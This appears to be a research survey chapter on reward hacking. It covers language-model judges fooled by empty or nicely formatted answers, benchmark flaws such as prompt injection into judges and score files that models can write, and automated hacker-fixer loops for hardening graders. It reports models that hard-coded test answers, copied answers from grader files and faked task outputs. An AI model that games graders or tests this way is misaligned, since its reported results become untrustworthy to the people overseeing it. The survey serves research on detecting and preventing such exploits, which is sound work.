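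## Language models as graders

Besides using language models to look for hacks, developers use them to grade answers, mainly those that fixed rules cannot check well. Researchers call such a model a *judge*. A judge can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, or that a paragraph of medical advice mentions the right warning signs. But judges also make systematic errors, and some policies have learned to exploit these errors within a few hundred training steps.

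### How a judge scores an answer

A *reference-based* judge receives the question, the policy's answer and the known correct answer. The standard prompt in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instructs the judge to compare only the final answers, ignore differences in formatting and reply YES or NO. The judge should also reply NO if the solution is unclear or incomplete. YES earns a reward of 1 and NO earns 0.

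Open-ended tasks often have no single correct answer, so developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the total weight of the credited criteria divided by the rubric's total. An answer credited with criteria worth 5 and 3 on a rubric worth 10 scores 0.8. A *reference-free* judge receives only the question and the answer.

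Language-model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, whereas rules for checking mathematical answers tend to reject too many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based check had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

The false positives often depend on surface features because a judge reads the whole response, so layout, tone and length can all affect its verdict. A rule-based check extracts one expression and ignores the rest. In ordinary answers, signs of careful work usually accompany correct results, so a judge that relies partly on those signs will still agree well with human graders. Training can teach a model to produce the signs without the correct results, because a heading is much easier to produce than a correct answer. The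 planted keyword "Certainly" spread through the arithmetic policy for a similar reason.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as a reference-based judge. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the base policy rose sharply despite a small penalty on it. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94.26% with only the words "Thought Process:". Nearly all of its other answers were similar opening lines with no solution after them. The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct.

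Zhao and colleagues then gave 12 judges ten empty responses of this kind, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. None of these responses answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive and the test needs no separate source of correct verdicts. They also compared most of the judges with human graders on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

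| Judge | Agreement with humans | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not given | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | not given | 6.0% | 37.3% |
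| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agree with humans almost equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts empty answers more than four times as often. The comparison with humans was unlikely to expose this error because it used answers from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which presumably attempted most questions.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models accept blank answers, even when given the correct one, because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own result instead of the policy's. The two match, so the judge replies YES. An experiment with Qwen2.5-72B supports this explanation. Hiding the question cut its average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH set. On a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.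 Hiding the question is also riskier there, because a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts gave mixed results. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Retraining the judge worked much better. To train Master-RM-7B, shown in the last row of the table, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The training data contained none of the ten test responses.

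### Identical runs with different outcomes

Zhao and colleagues describe a single collapse. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) repeated a training run with ten random seeds to measure how often it collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. They called a run collapsed if it produced at least 200 false positives among its 8,000 outputs, and five of the ten runs did. On MATH and GSM8K together, 88% of the false positives were completely empty outputs.

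They then hardened the judge by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy form, and the rest were realistic wrong answers and strings known to fool judges. They repeated the ten MATH runs with this judge:

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted outputs that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Runs that collapsed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
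| Runs that ended with outputs averaging under 30 words | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Hardening removed most of the false credit, although outputs still shrank in two runs. The policy was tiny and could solve only about a fifth of the problems even with the better judge, so empty answers could raise its score a lot. When Li, Wu and Liu used a policy with 7 billion parameters and the original judge, three runs produced between 96 and 191 false positives, just short of their threshold for collapse.

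The failure in Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) was even less regular, occurring in only one of 16 runs, which trained four models with four mixes of rewards. In that run, Qwen3-4B earned its reward only from questions in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the model's measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions correct, but only 6.7% of the 150 answers contained the reference answer. Su does not explain why the 31.3% is so far below the earlier peak.

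The model had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and sections called "Key context". When Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, the scores barely changed, so the error was systematic rather than random. Su also asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to answers from runs that had not gone wrong, without changing the content, and their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. Some of that increase may be deserved, since GPT-4o could have corrected an answer while reformatting it.

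SimpleQA was a held-out test, but GPT-4o graded it too, so it could not show whether the policy was exploiting the judge. New questions can show whether a policy has memorized its training data, but detecting exploitation of the judge also requires a different grader.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and, according to the account, has not seen the problem in "many more" runs since. It is hard to tell whether the new prompt is the reason. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of going wrong, 20 runs would all be clean 28% of the time, and it would take about 47 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

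### Judges that improve on fixed data and fail in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested in *From Accuracy to Robustness* whether a more accurate judge also makes a better reward. They started with rule-based checks of mathematical answers, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average. To recover these correct answers, they built a hybrid grader in which a judge rechecks every answer that fails the rules. This reduces false negatives but does little to limit the judge's false positives, because nearly all wrong answers fail the rules and go to the judge.

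The first judge was a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training. It raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, compared with 55.0 using rules alone. After fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of correct grading, the judge recognized 62% of the correct answers in a fixed set that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

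The fine-tuned judge was worse as a reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while the oracle, GPT-4o, gave the policy lower and lower scores. The policy had learned to output a single bracket or a long stretch of gibberish. The table compares this judge with General-Verifier, which other researchers had trained for the same purpose. Each figure is the best score reached during a run.

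| Training data | Rules only | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other fields) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The policy in the last row scored 36.4 before training, slightly higher than even the best checkpoint with the fine-tuned judge.

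Li, Wu and Liu also used General-Verifier as a reward, and all five of their runs collapsed, so its good results elsewhere don't show that it is safe. Their judge received solutions that broke off before reaching an answer, made up an answer itself and approved it. Huang and colleagues gave the judge only the final answer extracted from the solution, which may have prevented this.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the empty symbols, but the original version accepted 23.6%, and no policy exploited the original. They suggest that their policies were too weak to find its flaws. The difference could also be due to chance, because they compare individual runs, and half of Li, Wu and Liu's runs escaped collapse when only the random seed differed.

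xVerify was the most robust judge in these tests. It is *discriminative*, meaning it gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of worthless answer, while one judge that reasons before giving its verdict accepted 77.9% of one kind. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's and the policy kept improving.

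They offer two explanations. When a judge writes out its reasoning, a misleading answer has more text to influence. A judge trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones may also learn to ignore style. The second explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' results better, because their standard prompt also required a one-word verdict with no reasoning, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two-thirds of the empty answers.

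In Huang and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the worthless answers on average, but both the answers and the prompt were different. The prompt that Huang and colleagues describe for judges without special training leaves out the question, the change that helped most in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on mathematics. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and changing the prompt can affect the rate more than changing the model.

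### Rubrics

A policy graded against a rubric can collect false credit a little at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The oracle was a panel of three leading models from different companies.

Before training, both judges were checked on the base policy's answers to medical questions. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and gave undeserved credit on 10.3%. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% and gave undeserved credit on 4.8%. A developer could reasonably have accepted the weaker judge because it is much cheaper to run.

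Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers and listed the criteria that had newly earned credit. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

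The levels in this table partly reflect how the measure works. An inconsistent judge will sometimes reject a criterion at one check and credit it at the next, so newly credited criteria contain more errors than credited criteria in general. Inconsistency alone would not make the share of errors rise under the weak judge. That share could also have risen merely because the policy ran out of genuine improvements, but the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so the amount of false credit must have grown as well.

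With the weak judge, the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in false credit under the weak judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, such as a reason the reader could infer. In the remaining 29%, the answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the other judge, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound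 criteria into separate ones might therefore help with either judge, though the researchers did not test this.

They also found a warning sign that needs no oracle. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

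A better judge cannot fix a rubric that has the wrong criteria. Even when a model was trained with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that worked without it preferred the base model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so adding a claim could raise the score but never directly lower it, even if the claim was false. Mahmoud and colleagues present only correlational evidence that this caused the decline. Adding criteria with negative weights would be one way to test it.

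The panel members are also language models, so they may share some of the training judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The count of false credits is conservative because all three panel members must reject a criterion, but this requirement doesn't make their verdicts independent.

Planting a known bias in the judge avoids this difficulty. Wang, Hao and colleagues combined two judges. One scored each answer against a rubric, and the other added 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a particular layout, a phrase of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They tested each feature on instruction-following and health questions, in eight runs total.

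Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It never exploited the blessings on instruction-following questions or the layout on health questions. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in such answers for training to find them in time. In five of the six runs where the model did exploit the bias, its use of the feature surged within the first 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which was harder to produce. When told directly to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

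The damage did not always appear on other benchmarks. A model trained on instruction-following questions with the bias toward self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, while one trained without the bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model trained with the bias scored two points higher. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same traits as the planted bias.

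### Judges facing stronger models

A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's work without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, which is the drop mentioned in the first section. Nearly every judge rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them, on knowledge and reasoning questions as well as mathematics. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the drop was not simply due to stronger models making errors on different problems.

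The likely reason is that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model more often makes one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons consistently from it, so the result reads like a correct solution. A separate language model that checked for obvious errors found fewer in the stronger models' work.

If a judge accepts every correct answer, its Youden index *J* equals the share of wrong answers it rejects. In the example above, *J* would fall from 0.68 to 0.17, and training would need about four times as many steps to make the same progress, even if the errors were random. A developer who measured the judge on last year's outputs would expect a *J* of 0.68.

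Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a filter for wrong answers. GPT-4o was clearly better at filtering weaker models' answers, but on strong models' answers the two judges performed similarly, and neither improved accuracy by more than about ten points.

These results compare finished models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured the same drift during reinforcement learning. It could be worse there, because a policy in training adapts to one judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that training a model against its own reference-free verdicts made its answers more convincing but not more correct. The decline may be smaller for judges that have a reference answer, because they can check a plausible argument against it.

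Rule-based checks also get less reliable as models improve, but they err in the other direction. Huang and colleagues found that the rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. Developers who replace a judge with rules therefore still need to measure the grader again on the current policy's answers.

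## Searching for grader bugs with an adversarial model

Most of the errors described so far were found after a model had already earned credit from them. Developers can look for errors earlier by telling a model to get a high score without doing the task. They can then fix whatever it exploits. Such searches need few resources and find serious flaws. But they show what a model can do when told to cheat, which may differ from what it does when nobody asks it to.

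The simplest version of this search needs no language model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses fixed templates to make answers wrong or oddly formatted, then runs each altered answer through a lenient checker and a strict one. An answer that only the lenient checker accepts is a likely false positive. The lenient checkers accepted 56% to 87% of the wrong answers, but these figures mostly reflect which bugs the study planted. The results for existing software are more informative. Math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the correct value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they are wrong depends on how strict the task is about format.

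Another tool, jsonschema, could not parse any of the 80 wrong answers it was given, so it accepted none of them. A false-positive rate therefore means little without the share of answers the checker could parse.

### BenchJack

Fixed templates find only the mistakes their author thought of. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, instead had a coding agent, Claude Code, read a benchmark's source code and work out how to cheat it. Their system, BenchJack, has four steps:

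1. **Map what the scorer trusts.** The agent finds the code that runs the evaluation and computes scores. It notes every place where the scorer uses something that the tested model could have changed.
2. **Scan for flaws.** The agent goes through eight classes of flaw and records where each one occurs, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.
3. **Build a demonstration.** The agent writes a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The program must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a tested model.
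4. **Patch and repeat.** A second agent repairs the benchmark, and BenchJack audits the new version. The loop stops when BenchJack finds no working exploit or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from past incidents:

| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | SWE-bench Verified runs the model's patch and the tests in one environment, so a file added by the patch can change the reported results |
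| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public code repository includes the answers to 5,000 of its questions |
| Running submitted text as code | AgentBench's database scorer executes some answers as Python |
| Prompt injection | WebArena inserts the model's answer into a judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends |
| Weak string matching | Many WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the expected word, so a long list of common answers passes |
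| Gaps in the scoring logic | When scoring crashes, MLE-bench records no score, and later code doesn't treat a missing score as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the model can write |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives one environment administrator rights and control over the host machine's other environments |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its demonstrations got near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, whose tasks use several different scorers. In six of the ten, the main flaw was either poor isolation or reliance on output that the model could alter.

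Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage. In a benchmark with 500 tasks, a hundred single-task flaws can affect at most a fifth of the score, while one isolation failure can affect all of it. The errors in the MBPP tests and the logic checker differed in the same way.

One round of patching stopped nearly all of the original demonstrations, but BenchJack then found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues continued with those four. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each benchmark were hackable, and WebArena and OSWorld had no hackable tasks left.

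Wang and colleagues continued only with the benchmarks where the first patch had worked, so these results can't be generalized to the other six. In SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the model and the scorer share an environment, so the model could tamper with a patch there just as it could with the code the patch protects. "None" also means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The loop, as Wang and colleagues describe it, doesn't check that honest work still passes.

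They also turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. One check, which takes almost no effort, is to submit an empty answer to every task and investigate any task that awards points for it.

### The hacker-fixer loop

The repair loop that Zhong and colleagues built, which produced the false 93,862-fold speedup described earlier, uses three models. A *hacker* gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. A *fixer* edits the grader to block the method that worked. A *solver* then does the task honestly, and the edit stays only if the solver passes. Without this check, the fixer could block every hack by making the grader reject everything. The next round starts from the repaired grader, and the loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the rounds run out.

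To measure how common the problem is, Zhong and colleagues first told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks, without showing them the grading code. The models succeeded on 323 (16%). One task required a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. The models faked it in three unrelated ways, including a program that only prints the expected sizes. Blocking any one of these leaves the other two, which is why the loop repeats. Zhong and colleagues released the 323 tasks and 3,632 recorded hacks as a dataset, Terminal Wrench.

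The 16% is approximate. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the share rose from 15% to 53%. Both papers report 3,632 hacks, so the change probably comes from how the researchers handled tasks that appear in more than one collection.

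Two features of the loop help a weak hacker prepare a grader for stronger hackers. The hacker can read the grading code, so it can target particular checks instead of guessing. And when tasks share parts of a grader, the fixers pool general repairs, so a repair made for one task can protect the others. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench with Gemini 3 Flash, then attacked the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some attacks, they gave the stronger model one of 15 publicly reported exploits as a hint.

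| Loop used to repair the grader | Attacks with a known exploit that succeed | Attacks without hints that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% |
| Neither feature | 52% | 20% |
| Shared repairs only | 6% | 0% |
| Access to grading code only | 2% | 0% |
| Both features | 0% | 0% |

Sharing repairs across tasks works well here because all KernelBench tasks use the same scoring program. Zhong and colleagues evaluated the attacks on one task, and that task's final grader contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own loop.

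The zeros don't cover attackers who adapt to the repairs, because the attackers wrote their kernels once and Zhong and colleagues rescored those same kernels against each version of the grader. The loop's final grader was also unusable, since it rejected every honest kernel in the test. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the reference solution, which never calls the standard PyTorch function for compiling custom kernels. The fixers blocked that function along with the exploits, even though the example in the task instructions uses it. One fixer corrected the problem two rounds before the end, but later rounds copied the faulty repair back from the shared pool. The grader needed an extra repair outside the loop before it accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest kernels while still blocking every attack.

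### Weaker results on Terminal-Bench

The loop was much less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, even with a real solver. Attacks with known exploits succeeded 50% of the time before the repairs and 39% afterwards. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, a new test compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This blocked programs that faked success, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

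The results differ from KernelBench partly because each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, so fewer repairs apply to more than one task. Another difference is that people had found all eight known Terminal-Bench exploits, and the loop's hacker may never have generated them. Some tasks cannot be graded reliably as written. For example, one asks the agent to overwrite a file's contents before deleting it, but the test environment cannot distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion.

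The follow-up study points to a more important cause. The eight known exploits all interfere with programs that the tests rely on, such as the command shell or the Python interpreter, and they work because the agent and the tests share an environment. Zeng and colleagues moved the grader to a separate environment and copied only the agent's output files into it. They then ran an improved loop with GPT-5.6 Luna and attacked 102 tasks with the stronger Claude Opus 5:

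| Grader | Known exploits succeed | Attacks without hints succeed | Attacks with access to grading code succeed | Honest attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Loop only | 82% | 33% | 93% | 91% |
| Separate environment only | 18% | 30% | 96% | 94% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 63% | 91% |

Moving the grader stopped most of the known exploits before the loop made any repairs. The loop alone stopped few of them, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they patched benchmarks with a shared environment.

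Fewer honest attempts failed in this version because each repair had to pass three checks: a review of the edit, a replay of stored honest solutions and a new attempt by a solver. Without these checks, only 71% of honest attempts passed. The new attempt can catch faults that the replay misses. In one task, the repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed a new one because it no longer copied a file that the new solution needed.

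Even the best version depends partly on keeping the grading code secret. On KernelBench, where the earlier loop had reached 0%, Opus 5 still cheated a newly hardened grader in 81% of attempts when it could read the code.

### New tests that reject the reference solution

Rajan attempted a similar repair on 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had weak tests. A language model wrote new tests to catch known wrong patches, and a language-model judge decided whether each test would catch them. According to the judge, the new tests repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

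Rajan then ran eight of the tests that the judge had approved. Only one accepted the reference solution and rejected the wrong patch. Six failed on the reference solution, and the test runner could not load the eighth. One of the six expected a Django function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, but it does the reverse. The judge had assessed what each test was supposed to check and missed that seven of the eight didn't work.

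As a remedy, Rajan ran every new test on the reference solution before consulting the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed. Discarding the faulty tests from the first run would have left three repaired tasks, but letting the model try again after a failure raised the total to nine. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds of test.

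Nine may still be too high. The loop runs each new test on the reference solution, but it relies on the judge to decide whether the test would reject the wrong patch. Running the test on that patch would show whether it does. Even a test that passes both checks could reject a different correct fix, as the overspecified tests in SWE-bench do.

### Possible and actual exploitation

An attacker's success proves that a flaw is usable. How much the flaw inflates a model's score also depends on how often that model uses it and whether the model would have passed anyway. If an exploit always works, the inflation is

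share of tasks affected × share of attempts on them that use the exploit × share of those attempts that would otherwise have failed

Suppose one flaw affects every task, but a model exploits it in only 0.1% of attempts, half of which would otherwise have failed. This flaw adds 0.05 points to the score. A second flaw affects 5% of the tasks, and the model exploits it in 80% of attempts on them, half of which would also have failed otherwise. This one adds 2 points, 40 times as much. BenchJack would rate the first flaw as far worse, because its demonstration can use that flaw on every task.

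Models differ widely in how often they exploit the same flaws. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers or a checker that never opens one of the required files. The models received no instructions about cheating. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so no single inflation figure could describe that harness. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but not its later training, used exploits in 0.6% of runs.

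Using an exploit doesn't always raise the score. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 copied its answer from one of the grader's files. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task legitimately. Across the benchmark, similar restrictions cut exploits by 88% without lowering the success rate.

Some of the attacks in these audits are also unlikely to come from a tested model. Zhong and colleagues state that agents had not used the eight known Terminal-Bench exploits in practice. One of BenchJack's attacks on WebArena used a stand-in model that answered both the agent's requests and the judge's, but a tested model normally has no control over the judge. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence of real score inflation. They describe the audit as finding tests that accept incorrect solutions, but OpenAI mostly found tests that reject correct ones.

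An adversarial search can also miss false credit that requires no attack. Much of the false speedup on KernelBench came from a reference that ran too slowly, which benefited honest kernels as well. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reached a speedup of 12, so their grader could block every attack by that measure and still overstate ordinary results. An attacker who avoids doing the task would also be unlikely to produce the nearly correct programs that passed the weak MBPP tests.

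Those who build these tools reply that the next model may be able to exploit a flaw that nobody uses today. Zeng and colleagues' results partly support this. When models attacked the same 102 original Terminal-Bench tasks without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Opus 5 in 70%. But Gemini did slightly better than Sol (71% against 69%) on another collection of command-line tasks, so the ranking depends on the tasks. Thaman also found that some models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often.

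The reply is strongest for graders that will be used as training rewards, because training can make a rare exploit common, as it did in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs. Exploitation still isn't certain, since most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without distillation never learned to use an open loophole.

For published scores, the reply is weaker, because greater ability to cheat doesn't imply a greater tendency to do so. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments. Measuring the tendency would require giving successive models the same flawed tasks without telling them to cheat, then checking how they passed. Zeng and colleagues ran the original tasks without telling models to cheat, but they looked for hacks only among the instructed attacks. In the uninstructed runs, 93% of attempts passed, and some of those may have been hacks too.

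## Drawing the audit sample from rewarded outputs

An adversarial search finds flaws that a model could use. To learn how many of a policy's passes are undeserved, an auditor has to regrade a sample of those passes with an oracle. The share of passes that are wrong, called the *false share*, depends on the policy as much as on the grader, so the sample has to come from the policy whose score is in question.

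### How many outputs to check

If a bug affects a share *q* of outputs, a random sample of *n* outputs misses it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Suppose a bug affects 0.1% of the base policy's outputs and, after training, 60% of rewarded outputs.

| Sample | Chance of missing the bug |
|---|---|
| 200 outputs from the base policy | 82% |
| 3,000 outputs from the base policy | 5% |
| 10 rewarded outputs from the trained policy | 0.01% |
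| 10 rewarded outputs, with an oracle that recognizes only half of the false passes | 3% |

An auditor who samples from passing outputs can catch the bug while its trigger is still rare. At step 50 of the first section's worked example, the trigger appears in only 3.2% of outputs, but if honest outputs pass 30% of the time, it accounts for about 10% of passes. A random sample of 50 outputs then has a 20% chance of not including the trigger, compared with 0.5% for a random sample of 50 passing outputs.

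An audit that finds no false passes still sets an upper limit on their rate. Setting (1 − *q*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives a limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If 200 random outputs contain no false passes, the true rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. For the base policy in the example, that limit is 15 times the bug's actual rate, so an audit of this size could easily miss the bug.

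The rule is too pessimistic for very small samples, where the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A single clean output gives a limit of 95%, which is almost no information. In Zhang's audit of the MBPP tests, each of the three models had one task where the audit of the untrained model found no false positives, but more than half of the programs rewarded in training were false positives. The untrained models had passed the original tests on those tasks only one, four and one times in 16 attempts.

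These formulas assume independent outputs, and several answers to the same prompt are not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which grader failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

so 800 answers to 100 prompts are worth about 170 independent ones. Zhang's 2,821 false positives cluster in a few tasks, and the width of the resulting confidence interval implies that they carry about as much information as 66 independent ones. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore check one answer to each of many prompts.

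Measuring the false share takes more outputs than detecting a bug. If 60% of rewarded outputs are falsely rewarded because of a bug, checking ten of them will almost always reveal it, but estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 outputs.

The check on the oracle needs a sample-size calculation too. Zhang's first two attempts to validate the labels of wrong programs failed, and Zhang concluded that the second failure was predictable from the numbers in the plan. Zhang then required any such test to have a published calculation showing that a sound procedure would pass it at least 80% of the time. For example, if labels are 95% accurate, a test that allows no mistakes in 20 labels will reject them 64% of the time.

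### Where to draw the sample

Rewarded outputs are the right sampling frame for the false share, but other frames can answer other questions or find examples faster.

| Sampling frame | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Base-policy outputs | Errors that ordinary outputs already trigger | Exploits that are rare or absent before training |
| Failed tasks | Correct work that the grader rejects | Wrong work that the grader accepts |
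| Passed tasks | Wrong work that the grader accepts | Correct work that the grader rejects, and attempts to cheat that fail |
| Highest scores | Large errors in scores without a maximum, such as speedups | Small errors spread over many outputs |
| Outputs from a sudden rise in score | Exploits the policy has just learned | Exploits that spread slowly, and errors present from the start |
| Outputs whose probability rose most in training | Whatever training reinforced, even if it barely raised the score | Errors the base policy made just as often |

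An auditor can check base-policy outputs before any training. Zhang's 16 samples per task predicted the false rewards on MBPP well, but the same method would have missed the shortcut in the logic puzzles. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench drew on tasks that a model had failed, so it mostly found tests that reject correct work.

Passed tasks are enough to estimate how much a bug inflates a score, since failed attempts to cheat don't raise it. Estimating how often a model tries to cheat requires failed tasks too. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 programming-contest problems in folders with editable test files. On the clearly specified problems, Claude Code hard-coded answers to test cases in three runs, two of which failed the visible tests anyway, according to the study's tables.

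The last frame in the table follows from the covariance identity in the first section. Selection enlarges the error through outputs that training made more likely and that the grader overrates. An auditor with access to both the trained and base policies can sample outputs from the trained policy and compute each output's log probability under the trained policy minus its log probability under the base policy. The auditor can then read the outputs with the largest differences first. Many of them will show genuine learning, so the ranking is only a guide to where to look.

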